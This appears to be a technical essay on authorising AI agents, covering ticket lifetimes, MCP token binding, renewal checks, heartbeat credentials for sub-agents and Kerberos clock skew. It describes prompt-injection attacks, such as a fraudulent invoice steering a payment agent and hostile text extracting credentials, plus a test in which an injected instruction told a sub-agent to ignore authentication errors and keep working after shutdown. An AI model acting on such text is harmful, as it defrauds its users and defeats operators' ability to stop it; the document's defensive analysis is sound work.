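Suppose the fraudulent invoice with the changed bank details arrives at 09:05 and the agent believes it. The agent signs a proof with its own key and sends the payment order with its own ticket. The bank correctly finds that the ticket is still valid and that the sender holds the right key. It then makes the payment, because neither check covers why the agent is paying.

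Surapani and colleagues treat such an attack as a way around authorisation, not just a mistake by the model. For each action, they ask separately who gave the agent the authority to take it and where the information behind it came from. Both questions apply to the firm's mail, because the agent has permission to read it and any stranger can send a message. A ticket helps to answer the question about authority, but it doesn't show whether the text that prompted the payment should have been allowed to influence the agent.

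Some newer systems try to check this as well. Dantuluri and Sundi describe one called PAuth, which works out from the user's request where each value in an action should come from. A service can then tell a legitimate value from one an attacker has inserted. In the invoice example, such a check could require the account number to come from the firm's list of suppliers. The amount is harder to check because the agent has to read it from the invoice, though the agent can compare it with the debt recorded in the firm's accounts system.

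### Keeping the credential away from the model

An attacker can also use hostile text to get the agent to reveal a credential. If the model can read its ticket or key, it may copy either into a message, a web request or a public comment. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that a coding agent could expose the secrets of the automated workflow it ran in.

One remedy is a *broker*, a separate program that holds the credentials and uses them for the agent, as Sweeney's delegation server does with the bank's tokens. The model writes the order but never sees the key, so hostile text cannot persuade it to reveal the key.

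A security module also keeps the key from the model, but it typically signs whatever the agent's software gives it. A broker can read the order first and refuse payments above a limit or to unknown accounts.

Dantuluri and Sundi built their issuer in about 160 lines of Python. It also acts as a broker, and every action goes through it. It checks the ticket's signature, whether anyone has cancelled the ticket, whether it belongs to the agent presenting it, and whether it allows the action. These checks take about 2.6 microseconds.

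The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and refused all 200,000 random or altered tickets. Those refusals are weak evidence, because a random guess at a signature has almost no chance of success. In a more informative test, an attacker who could present the agent's identity to the broker successfully used a stolen ticket. Tying tickets to an identity therefore helps only as far as the firm can protect that identity.

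Dantuluri and Sundi also report that their broker stops a confused deputy, but it can refuse only what the agent's permissions rule out. A misled invoice agent could still ask it to:

- pay a new account, if the permissions do not restrict who can receive money
- pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived
- fetch the firm's mail, which the agent needs to read, and then send it to someone else through any channel it may use.

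The broker could hold some of these orders until the bookkeeper approves them. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tested their broker with a live model.

### How widely agents use bound tickets

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) matters most here because so many agents use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional, but a client that uses it over the web must send its ticket as a bearer token with every request. The standards these rules build on include neither DPoP nor mutual-TLS binding. Servers that run on the agent's own machine should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

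Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that issuers keep access tokens short-lived, as Kerberos tickets are, to reduce the harm from leaks. It also requires clients and servers to store tokens securely, but MCP does not require proof of possession. Its two official authorisation extensions are for machines without a user present and for companies with a central login system. Both are off by default, and neither is DPoP.

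Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP's protection against stolen tokens as partial in their comparison of agent tools, because each server must refuse tokens meant for another server. But using a token doesn't require a secret key, so a thief who copies a token for the bank's MCP server can still use it there.

Researchers found no built-in protection against stolen tokens in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. They tested LangGraph by running a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code that runs tools in the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can add DPoP or mutual TLS, but an agent built with the default settings will have neither.

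| System | Type of ticket | Tie to a key |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Bearer, with a short lifetime recommended | Not in the rules |
| LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Up to the developer | None by default |
| A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents | Bearer, including short-lived signed tokens | None described |
| ACP, a Linux Foundation protocol for the same purpose | Bearer | Mutual TLS available as an option |
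| Sweeney's draft | 15 minutes recommended | Required |

The entries for A2A and ACP may be out of date because they come from Louck and colleagues' November 2025 comparison of the protocols.

Many deployed servers lack more basic protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, of which over 40% offered tools without authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

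MCP's maintainers now plan to add DPoP. In March 2026 a proposal was under review, but it was not among their priorities. In August they made DPoP a priority, along with agent identities that would replace pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. In their November roadmap, they plan to finish the DPoP specification and get developers to adopt it widely, though the working group responsible is still forming. The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers do not promise in the roadmap that it will include DPoP.

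DPoP signs web requests, so it does not directly cover MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it without web requests. EPOP, a draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, would extend key-bound tokens to such connections.

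## How short can the lifetime be when the agent works for hours?

A ticket's lifetime still matters because few agents tie their tickets to a key, and an intruder on the agent's machine can use even a key-bound ticket. But AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a ticket that covered such a whole task would give a thief hours to use it.

An agent can work all day on ten-minute tickets if it always has a fresh one for the next request. But the credential it uses to renew them then has to last as long as the task, so a thief will prefer to steal that.

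### When a ticket runs out halfway

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) describes the simplest failure. A reader's script that fetched data from Microsoft's servers stopped with an error after roughly an hour because its access token had expired.

Agent software has had similar trouble. An engineer at Arcade.dev, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, noticed that some MCP clients never asked for a refresh token, so they worked on the first day but made the user sign in again the next morning. The July 2026 version of MCP describes how clients can request refresh tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects these tokens to become particularly important as agents keep working long after the user has left.

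A failed renewal can also leave a task half done. GitGuardian warns of partial writes and repeated actions. If the invoice agent marks an invoice as paid in the accounts system and then cannot renew its bank ticket, the firm's books will show a payment that never took place. When the agent restarts, it may repeat steps that already succeeded.

An ordinary program can resend a request with the same identifier, which lets the service recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead plan the step again after a timeout. It might change the details, split the request in two or use a different tool, so the identifiers would no longer match. The agent's software can avoid some of these problems by checking, before it starts a group of related steps, that every ticket has enough time left.

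Refresh tokens let the agent keep working, but many have no final deadline like Kerberos's renew-till. Microsoft's refresh tokens expire only after 90 days without use or when someone revokes them, so an agent that pays invoices once a week would keep its token alive indefinitely. Since January 2021, customers have not been able to change these limits through their token policies. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, a user's refresh token generally stays valid until the user withdraws permission or another event revokes it, although companies can set a session limit for access to Google Cloud itself.

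*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and credentials between sessions, describes tokens that remain valid after the consent behind them has ended. It found almost no work on retiring a token when the agent's authority lapses.

### What a renewal should check

If the issuer checks only that the refresh token is genuine, anyone holding that token can keep renewing ten-minute tickets and have as much access as with one ticket lasting until 17:00. Renewal protects more if the issuer also checks whether the agent should still have access.

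Before renewing a ticket, the issuer should check that the task is still open. Zhou and Zhang note that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorised. Another agent may have spent the whole budget, or an earlier attempt may have completed the job. If the invoice agent has paid everything by 11:00, the issuer should stop renewing then, even if the grant runs until 17:00. The issuer should check this with the accounts system, because a misled agent could keep reporting that it had more to do.

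At each refresh, the issuer can check whether the bookkeeper has withdrawn consent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, so that a withdrawn permission takes effect when the next refresh fails. The bookkeeper then waits at most one ticket lifetime after changing their mind. Each refresh adds a short delay.

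The hardest thing to check is whether the agent is still the same one, because an agent can change while it works. Surapani and colleagues list a new model, a new prompt and poisoned memory among the reasons to withdraw an agent's authority. They would also require fresh approval when an agent gains a tool, since an agent approved to read a calendar might later be able to send email or make payments.

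*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user, when giving the grant, set a ceiling on what the agent may ever do and list the changes under which the grant stays valid. If any other change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. The agent's permissions can shrink at any time, but they can grow only on specified evidence and never past the ceiling.

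Several of the changes that Zhang and Zhang list could affect the invoice agent:

| What changes | Example | What the issuer could do at the next renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Model or instructions | The supplier of the agent replaces its model at noon | Renew only if the grant allows the new model |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool that uploads files | Work out again what the agent can do, and narrow the ticket |
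| Sub-agents | The agent hands a task to a sub-agent with a different model | Issue a ticket for that task only |
| Stage of the task | The agent moves from reading invoices to paying them | Issue the first bank ticket only now |
| Source of instructions | The agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a permanent rule | Wait until the bookkeeper has reviewed the rule |

The change of stage is easy to miss because the agent's model, tools and instructions stay the same, and only the consequences of its next action differ.

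Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if the monitor sees every protected action and correctly identifies its possible effects. A bank's issuer is in a much weaker position because it cannot inspect the memory of an agent running on someone else's computer. It could ask the firm for a signed statement about the agent, but then it would have to trust the firm.

Existing systems make cruder checks. SPIRE, for example, is open-source software that issues credentials to programs, following a standard called SPIFFE. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, a helper on each machine identifies a program by properties such as its user account or container. These properties would not change if somebody altered the AI agent's prompt or poisoned its memory.

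A thief with a copied refresh token would pass the task and consent checks, because at 09:10 there are still invoices to pay and the bookkeeper has not withdrawn permission. The issuer also has to require proof of possession to stop the thief.

### What short tickets demand of the issuer

If *N* agents each hold *k* tickets that last *T* seconds and replace each one just as it expires, the issuer receives *Nk*/*T* requests per second. Suppose a large company has 10,000 agents with three tickets each, for a total of 30,000 tickets. One-hour tickets produce about 8 requests per second, five-minute tickets 100, and thirty-second tickets 1,000.

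Renewing at the last moment is risky, so most software renews earlier. By default, SPIRE replaces a program's certificate halfway through its life. This doubles the number of requests, but if the issuer fails, every agent's tickets still have at least half their lifetime left.

| Ticket lifetime | Requests per second, renewing at the end | Requests per second, renewing at half-life | Longest outage that stops no agent | Every ticket has expired after |
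|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3 | 0.7 | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 1 hour | 8 | 17 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 100 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 200 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 2,000 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |

The number of requests is manageable until tickets become very short. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default limit of 500 signing requests per second from one network address for each type of credential. If all the agents shared an address, renewing thirty-second tickets halfway through their lifetime would produce four times that many requests, but the company could spread the agents across several addresses or raise the limit.

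Outages are harder to deal with. A company can plan for an issuer that is occasionally down for a few minutes, but if tickets last only thirty seconds, a slow restart would stop every agent.

The company can make tickets survive longer outages by having agents renew them earlier. If agents renew after a fraction *f* of the lifetime, the issuer receives *Nk*/(*fT*) requests per second, and each ticket has at least (1 − *f*)*T* left when an outage begins. Renewing five-minute tickets after 75 seconds would produce 400 requests per second and cover outages of up to 3 minutes 45 seconds. A stolen ticket would still last five minutes at most.

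The agents also have to detect quickly when the issuer recovers. After a failed attempt to reach the server, SPIRE's helper waits five seconds and tries again, then waits 1.5 times as long after each further failure, up to four minutes. Ignoring a small random adjustment, it tries 104 seconds after the first failure and next at 161 seconds. If a company's certificates last five minutes and the server is down for 105 seconds, some certificates will expire at 150 seconds, although the server has been working again for 45 seconds. The company can prevent this by setting a shorter maximum wait.

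SPIRE also has a setting for companies that want to survive a long outage, but it requires longer-lived certificates. The company specifies how much downtime its certificates must cover, with a minimum of 24 hours. The certificates must last at least 12 hours longer than that, so they have to be valid for at least 36 hours.

The request rates in the table are averages. If all 10,000 agents start at 09:00 with five-minute tickets, they will send 30,000 renewal requests at about 09:02:30. At 500 requests per second, the issuer needs a minute to answer them. Microsoft avoids such peaks by giving each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes. SPIRL, a commercial system for issuing credentials to programs, has each machine wait a random time of up to 60 seconds before it replaces certificates signed with an old key. That delay makes little difference to a one-hour certificate,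 but a thirty-second ticket could expire during it.

### One heartbeat for all the sub-agents

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) tries to shorten access to seconds without having every agent return to an issuer. The paper's main example is a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token, to fix a company's software. When the assistant begins to produce faulty code, its operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents, which Deochake calls *zombie agents*, keep changing the software until their tokens expire.

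In Deochake's design, the parent agent signs a short message called a *heartbeat* every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. A service refuses any sub-agent that cannot present a recent heartbeat, so the operator can stop all the sub-agents by stopping the parent.

1. The parent creates a key pair that it uses only for heartbeats. It gives each child its own secret key and a credential, which contains the child's public key and a hash that ties the child to this parent. The services store the parent's heartbeat public key in advance.
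2. Every ten seconds, the parent divides the current time by ten seconds and rounds down, which gives the number of the current period. It hashes this number together with its heartbeat public key and signs the result.
3. When a child contacts a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge, the period number and the parent's signature with its own key.
4. The service works out the current period from its own clock, and refuses the child if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.
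5. The service checks the parent's signature, the hash that ties the child to the parent, and the child's signature. It accepts the child only if all three are correct.

If *A* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the largest clock error, a child loses access no later than

*A* + *h* + *ε*

after its parent stops. With the default settings, *A* is 30 seconds and *h* is 10, so the limit is 40 seconds before any clock error.

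The extra interval comes from the rounding. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 09:00:00. Services accept it during that ten-second period and the next three, until 09:00:40. The parent's children keep their access for almost 40 seconds if the operator stops the parent just after 09:00:00, and for 31 seconds if the operator stops it at 09:00:09, just before the next heartbeat is due.

A heartbeat works much like a 40-second ticket that the parent renews for all its children with a single signature every ten seconds. Each heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 10,000 children every ten seconds takes 1,000 messages and 168 kilobytes per second. The services need only the stored public key and a clock, so they can keep working when the issuer is down. The faster of Deochake's two implementations took about 0.16 milliseconds to fully verify a child.

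### What happened when the parent stopped

Deochake tested the design with sub-agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to review code, query databases and run commands. These tests had a 20-second limit, half the default.

In the main test, five sub-agents were working when Deochake killed their parent. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake measured, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

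The sub-agents made about four calls per second in both cases, so the heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by giving them less time. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls in an hour, or up to about 160 within the default 40-second limit. The advantage over one-hour tokens is therefore much larger than the difference between 175 and 48 calls suggests, but a company that uses the default settings should expect more than 48.

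The method also worked through several levels of delegation. Deochake set up 49 agents, with one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. Within 16 seconds of the top agent being killed, services refused all the others, inside the 20-second limit. In a separate three-level test with a limit of eight seconds, a grandchild agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, 0.16 seconds over the limit, possibly because of the timing of the test's checks.

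In another test, a hostile instruction told a sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working after the shutdown. When the only defenses were filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the sub-agent made 20 more calls. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed. An expired ticket would have stopped it just as well, because the service checks the expiry date regardless of what the model has read, but a heartbeat expires sooner.

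Lost heartbeats can shut out agents that nobody meant to stop. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 periods and found that services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when the network dropped 10% of heartbeats. A child that already has a heartbeat must miss four in a row before it loses access, and the chance of that is 0.01%, so most of the refusals probably came from children that missed their first heartbeat and had no older one to use. This would also explain why the simulation recorded refusals at 1% loss, when no child missed two heartbeats in a row.

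Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01%, as did having the parent sign heartbeats for three future periods and send them early. But early heartbeats keep working after a shutdown, so three of them would raise the post-shutdown limit from 40 seconds to about 70, unless the operator could also tell every service to reject the parent's key.

The simulation assumed that heartbeats are lost independently, but a network fault often blocks many in a row. Deochake acknowledges that a 40-second failure in delivery would freeze every child. The same would happen if the parent crashed, because the services cannot distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. The children might also form groups that no heartbeat reaches. When each child passed heartbeats to three others, about 11% of the children never received any, but passing them to five others solved this.

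### How far heartbeats improve on a short ticket

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement from comparing the 40-second limit with a one-hour token. The improvement is 7.5-fold against a five-minute certificate, which the paper also lists. A thirty-second ticket would have a slightly shorter limit than the heartbeat, but it would put a heavy load on the issuer, and the agent could keep working only through brief issuer outages.

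Heartbeats also give less protection against a thief than against a runaway sub-agent, because they are not secret. The parent sends them to every child, and the children show them to services, so a thief who can watch either exchange will keep receiving new ones. Deochake argues that a thief who copies a child's key and its latest heartbeat can use them only until that heartbeat is too old, but this holds only if the thief can't get newer ones. Deochake sets the child's token to last much longer than usual, for example 24 hours, because the heartbeat is supposed to provide the effective end time.

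In Deochake's theft test, the thief and the real child both had access while the parent was running, and services refused both 13.2 seconds after it stopped. Deochake calls this 295 times better than a one-hour token, although 3,600 seconds divided by 13.2 is about 273. Both figures leave out the time before someone stops the parent. If nobody notices the theft, a thief who keeps getting heartbeats can keep access until the 24-hour token expires, whereas a thief with only a five-minute ticket loses access within five minutes.

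The operator could stop one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all the parent's children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child, or a thief with its key, could apparently use a copy from another child. Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can maintain every child's access until the operator has told each service to reject the key. Deochake therefore assumes that the parent keeps this key in protected hardware.

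A firm could require both a heartbeat and a five-minute ticket. The heartbeat would stop the sub-agents soon after a shutdown, and the ticket's short lifetime would limit the harm from an unnoticed theft, but the issuer would again have to handle frequent renewals.

Deochake works at SentinelOne, a security company, and ran the tests on a single workstation, with simulated delays for longer distances. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that the method limits how long sub-agents can continue, provided the method's assumptions about clocks and keys hold. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds that stopping a credential does not necessarily stop work that a service has already accepted.

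Adoption would be easiest inside a single company that controls both the agents and the services. Deochake added the check to three styles of agent software, using 14 to 18 lines of code for each. The invoice agent's bank would also have to add the check and store a key for every customer's parent agent.

### Lifetimes in current use

Most large issuers default to a lifetime of about an hour, far longer than the ten-minute ticket in the invoice example. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, issues temporary credentials that let a program take on a *role*, a set of permissions. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, fixes the lifetime of access tokens from its built-in server at 60 minutes. SPIRE issues certificates and signed tokens, which have different default lifetimes.

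| Issuer and credential | Default lifetime | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra access token | 60 to 90 minutes, at random | 10 minutes to 1 day |
| Google Cloud service account token | 1 hour | 5 minutes to 12 hours |
| Google Cloud agent identity token | 1 hour | Shorter if its certificate is about to expire |
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
| Okta access token, built-in server | 1 hour | Fixed |
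| SPIRE certificate | 1 hour | Set by the administrator |
| SPIRE signed token | 5 minutes | Set by the administrator |
| SPIRL signed token | 24 hours | Not stated |

A company's issuer may not offer very short tickets. Microsoft's minimum is ten minutes and AWS's is fifteen, so the invoice agent could get its ten-minute ticket from Microsoft but not from AWS. AWS also limits credentials to one hour when a program uses one role to obtain another, according to its *Methods to assume a role*, and Google allows service account tokens to last longer than an hour only if an administrator permits it.

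Google's agent identity tokens, designed specifically for AI agents, last an hour by default, and nobody can cancel one early. An agent can optionally request a token tied to its certificate. An hour is a long time for the ordinary bearer version, because anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires.

Default lifetimes can vary widely even for the same type of credential. SPIRE and SPIRL both issue signed tokens in the SPIFFE format, but by default SPIRL's last 288 times as long. This may soon matter for agents, because an IETF working group has adopted the proposal in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). According to Deochake, the proposal treats agents much like other programs that need such credentials. A company that follows it would still have to check what lifetime its software uses.

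Microsoft now also allows some access tokens to last between 24 and 28 hours and relies on prompt cancellation. Both the program and the service must be able to receive news of events such as a disabled account.

Agent protocols often don't set a token lifetime. Louck and colleagues found that one protocol's guidelines recommended short-lived tokens but did not require them. In their example, a travel-booking agent's token lasts for hours, so a thief could use it to repeat a hotel reservation.

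### Choosing a lifetime

GitGuardian suggests lifetimes according to the type of agent:

- 5 to 15 minutes for an assistant that works with a user present
- 15 to 60 minutes for routine background work
- 1 to 6 hours for some stages of a long autonomous task, with a separate credential for each stage.

This makes renewal easier, but it gives the longest tickets to agents that may run overnight with nobody watching. GitGuardian itself says that more powerful credentials should have shorter lifetimes, and that dividing a long task into stages matters more than the exact lifetime. It is safer to base each ticket's lifetime on what the ticket allows the agent to do.

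A firm can first set a minimum ticket lifetime based on the longest issuer outage its agents need to survive. If agents renew halfway through a ticket's lifetime, tickets must last at least ten minutes to cover a five-minute outage. If agents renew a quarter of the way through, 6 minutes 40 seconds is enough.

The possible loss then limits how long a ticket can last. If a thief can take 1,000 euros every ten seconds and the firm can afford to lose 5,000, a newly issued ticket can last at most about 50 seconds. That is shorter than the minimum lifetime that Microsoft, Google or AWS allows, and too short for the outage the firm wants to cover. So the firm should keep the longer ticket and cap the total amount that can be spent with it.

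For the invoice agent, this could lead to the following choices:

| What the ticket allows | Lifetime | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public price list | 1 hour | None |
| Reading the firm's mail | 10 minutes | Invoices folder only, and a ticket tied to a key |
| Paying approved suppliers | 10 minutes | A spending limit for the whole day, and a ticket tied to a key |
| Adding a new supplier or deleting records | About a minute, for one use | The bookkeeper approves each action |

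The mail ticket has the same short lifetime as the payment ticket because the firm cannot recall a stolen message. The price list is public, so shortening its ticket's lifetime would add work for the issuer without protecting anything.

For the most serious actions, the limit on uses that South recommends matters more than how many minutes the ticket lasts. The service must check the remaining uses and reserve one in a single step. Otherwise, the agent and a thief could present the same one-use ticket at the same moment, and the service might accept both requests. If the agent misses its one-minute window because the issuer is down, it can ask the bookkeeper again. A delay in adding a supplier will usually cost the firm less than a fraudulent account on its approved list.

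## What happens when the clocks disagree?

A ten-minute ticket lasts ten minutes only if the service that checks it has an accurate clock. The bank in the invoice example compares the ticket's end time with its own clock. If that clock is slow, or if the bank accepts tickets past their end time in case the clocks disagree, a thief can use a stolen ticket for longer than the issuer intended.

### The real life of a five-minute ticket

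Let *E* be the end time in the ticket and *g* the service's *skew tolerance*, the clock difference it deliberately allows. Let *b* be the amount by which the service's clock runs behind. At true time *t*, this clock shows *t* − *b*, and the service accepts the ticket as long as that is no later than *E* + *g*. The last moment at which the ticket works is therefore

*E* + *g* + *b*.

Kerberos services usually allow clocks to differ by up to five minutes. A service with a correct clock therefore accepts a five-minute ticket issued at 09:00 until 09:10, which doubles its stated lifetime. A service whose clock is two minutes slow accepts it until 09:12. The issuer's clock also matters, because the issuer uses it to set the ticket's end time. If that clock is a minute fast, the ticket issued at 09:00 is marked to end at 09:06, and the slow service accepts it until 09:13. If both clocks are slow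 by the same amount, the errors cancel.

Five minutes of tolerance adds about 1% to the life of an eight-hour ticket, so it hardly mattered at Athena. For very short tickets it changes the odds completely. Take a thief who needs five minutes and copies a five-minute ticket at a random moment before its end time, with all clocks correct:

| Skew tolerance | How long the ticket really works | Chance that the thief finishes |
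|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 0% |
| 15 seconds | 5 minutes 15 seconds | 5% |
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

In the last row, the thief would finish regardless of the ticket's lifetime, because even a ticket copied in the last second before its end time works for five more minutes. An issuer that wants a ticket to stop working after ten minutes can set the end time five minutes away, but it cannot make a ticket's actual lifetime shorter than the five-minute tolerance.

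A service whose clock is fast rejects tickets too early. If the clock is six minutes fast and the service allows no tolerance, it refuses every five-minute ticket, even a new one. With five minutes of tolerance on the end time, the agent could use each ticket for four minutes. But a Kerberos service would still refuse the agent, because the time in the agent's authenticator would differ from the service's clock by more than the five minutes allowed.

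The authenticator check is less effective against a thief who has the session key, because the thief can put any time in an authenticator. Suppose the clock on the firm's file server is an hour slow, so the server refuses the bookkeeper's workstation, whose clock is right. A thief who has copied a ticket that expired at 13:00, along with its session key, can set the authenticator back an hour and use the ticket until 14:05. The bookkeeper's failed requests should at least lead somebody to check the server's clock.

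### Why five minutes?

MIT's developers chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", according to Davis and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the software. Few machines set their clocks automatically in the mid-1980s, and people setting them by hand would have found a shorter tolerance hard to meet. A longer one seemed risky because nobody had yet written the replay cache.

In *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System*, Bellovin and Merritt (1990) thought five minutes was far too long. Defenders of the design argued that an attacker was unlikely to manage a replay in that time, but Bellovin and Merritt replied that an intruder would have the software ready before capturing anything. By 1996, Davis and colleagues were suggesting 5 to 15 seconds, since a message took about a quarter of a second to go from Boston to Auckland and back.

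Most machines now set their clocks by querying a time server through the *Network Time Protocol* (NTP). *BigTime* (Huppert, Moura and colleagues, 2025; updated June 2026) examined the time services of seven large companies. Apple, Google and Microsoft alone supply the default time for at least 6.6 billion devices. The services were accurate when measured against four machines with satellite clocks, except that three Microsoft servers were wrong by up to 50 milliseconds for several hours. Kerberos tolerates an error 6,000 times as large.

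In *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (2015), Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues sent time requests across the internet and got answers from 10.1 million machines, of which 1.7 million were wrong by at least ten seconds. These figures describe the servers, not the machines that ask them for the time. Many of the servers were running very old software, and the survey is now eleven years old.

A clock that is minutes out is more likely to have failed, lost power or taken its time from a bad source than to have drifted. Deochake gives 1.7 seconds a day as typical drift for a cheap, uncorrected quartz clock, which would take almost six months to drift by five minutes. On 19 November 2012, two time servers at the US Naval Observatory went back about 12 years, and login servers that relied on them stopped working. No reasonable tolerance covers an error that large, so a service whose machines are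 properly synchronised gains little from allowing a difference of minutes instead of seconds.

### Which comes first, the clock or the ticket?

A service needs the right time to judge whether a ticket is still valid, so it has to get the time from a source it trusts. But to know that a time message is genuine and recent, it needs something like a ticket. Bellovin and Merritt doubted that it made sense to build an authentication system on a time service that itself needed authentication. In their view, Kerberos required trust among four parties: the client, the service, the issuer and the time server.

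The time servers of 1990 were not secure enough for Kerberos to rely on. Many hosts still used unauthenticated time protocols, though authenticated ones existed. Some took the time from WWV, a US government radio station, and Bellovin and Merritt noted that a weak fake transmitter in the right place could drown out the real signal.

The problem is clearest when a machine restarts after a power failure and cannot rely on its own clock. Davis and colleagues describe an attacker who has recorded all of the previous day's network traffic, has since obtained one of that day's session keys, and plays the recording back. Every message is genuine and their times agree, so the machine accepts yesterday's date and treats the stolen key as new. Protecting the time service with Kerberos tickets would not help, because the machine would need a reliable clock to tell that those tickets were old.

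As a remedy, Bellovin and Merritt proposed letting any service insist on a challenge instead of an authenticator. The service sends a new random number, and the client must answer it with the session key, as in Needham and Schroeder's protocol. This adds a pair of messages each time the client uses a ticket, and the service has to remember each challenge until the answer arrives.

A challenge proves that the other party holds the session key now, but it does not give the service the correct time. A thief who has copied both the ticket and the key can answer the challenge, and a service with a slow clock will still accept the ticket after its end time.

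### One challenge at start-up

Davis and colleagues realised that a machine needs the challenge only when it joins the network. After that it can keep time for itself. If the firm's file server restarts, it gets the time as follows:

1. The file server sends the Kerberos issuer its own name, the name of a time service and a number it has never used before.
2. The issuer returns a ticket for the time service. With it comes a second packet, encrypted under the file server's long-term key, which contains the number, a new session key, and the times at which that key was created and will expire.
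3. The file server decrypts the packet and finds its number. The issuer must have written the packet after receiving the request, so the creation time is recent, and the file server sets its clock by it. It then sends the time service the ticket and an ordinary authenticator containing this time.
4. The time service returns the time from the authenticator, which shows that the reply is fresh, together with the exact time. Both are encrypted under the session key.

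The first two messages are enough to break the circular dependency, and they are nearly the same as an ordinary Kerberos login. The request already had a field for the number, so Davis and colleagues did not have to change the issuer.

Davis and colleagues did have to change how the client chose the number. MIT's software had taken it from the system clock, but if the clock went backwards, the client could repeat an old number. An attacker who had recorded the old reply and knew its session key could then send that reply again. In their test version, they stored the last number in a file and added one each time. A machine that cannot store a file safely needs random numbers, which were hard to produce in 1996. They considered using the effect of air turbulence on disk speed, but on some machines this yielded only one random bit a minute.

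An attacker can also hold back the issuer's reply. If it arrives ten minutes late, the file server sets its clock ten minutes slow. The file server can prevent this by timing the exchange and discarding any reply that takes more than a few seconds.

A user's workstation can use Kerberos without setting its clock. It subtracts its own time from the creation time in the login reply, stores the difference, and adds it to its own time whenever Kerberos needs the time. The stored difference becomes inaccurate after several days, but most users log in again before then. Ticket issuers still need correct clocks, especially if one organisation's tickets must work in another.

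Davis and colleagues wanted this because they did not expect separate organisations ever to keep their clocks synchronised. Large company networks were usually formed by connecting smaller ones, and rival departments resisted central control of their machines. Internet providers could not force home customers to set their clocks, and online buyers and sellers shared no administrator. A travelling employee's laptop might move between several organisations' networks and would have to reset its clock each time.

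Device makers have since solved much of this by setting the time themselves, without asking any of these organisations. But an agent that works with several services can still use the stored difference. The invoice agent could keep a separate difference for the bank, the mail provider and the accounts company, and use each one to date the signed proofs it sends to that service.

An agent whose clock is fast faces another risk, which Davis and colleagues credit Li Gong with identifying. Suppose the agent's clock is 30 minutes fast and it holds a one-hour ticket valid from 09:00. At 09:05 it sends a payment order dated 09:35. A thief on the network blocks the order, keeps a copy and delivers it to the bank at 09:35, when the date looks right. The replay cache doesn't catch it because the bank has never seen the order, and correcting the agent's clock in the meantime doesn't help either. A ten-minute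 ticket would have prevented this, because it would have expired before 09:35 even with five minutes' tolerance.

### Heartbeats at a slow service

Errors of seconds matter for heartbeats, the signed messages that keep sub-agents' credentials alive in Deochake's design, because these are meant to stop working within 40 seconds of a shutdown. Deochake tested services with progressively slower clocks:

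| How far the service's clock was behind | How long sub-agents kept access after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 80 seconds |

A slow clock extended access by about as much time as it was behind, as the formula for tickets predicts. The last figure is 80 rather than 85 because services count time in ten-second periods. A fast clock shortened access.

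Deochake's printed verification algorithm rejects heartbeats that are too old but doesn't check for heartbeats dated in the future. Yet Deochake reports that services in the experiments did reject future heartbeats, so the program presumably included a check that the printed version lacks. Anyone who builds the system from the paper has to decide whether to add that check, and either choice has drawbacks.

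If services reject heartbeats dated in the future, a service whose clock is behind shuts out honest sub-agents. When the clock is 30 seconds behind, the newest heartbeat always appears to come from the future. A sub-agent could get in only by keeping older heartbeats and trying those.

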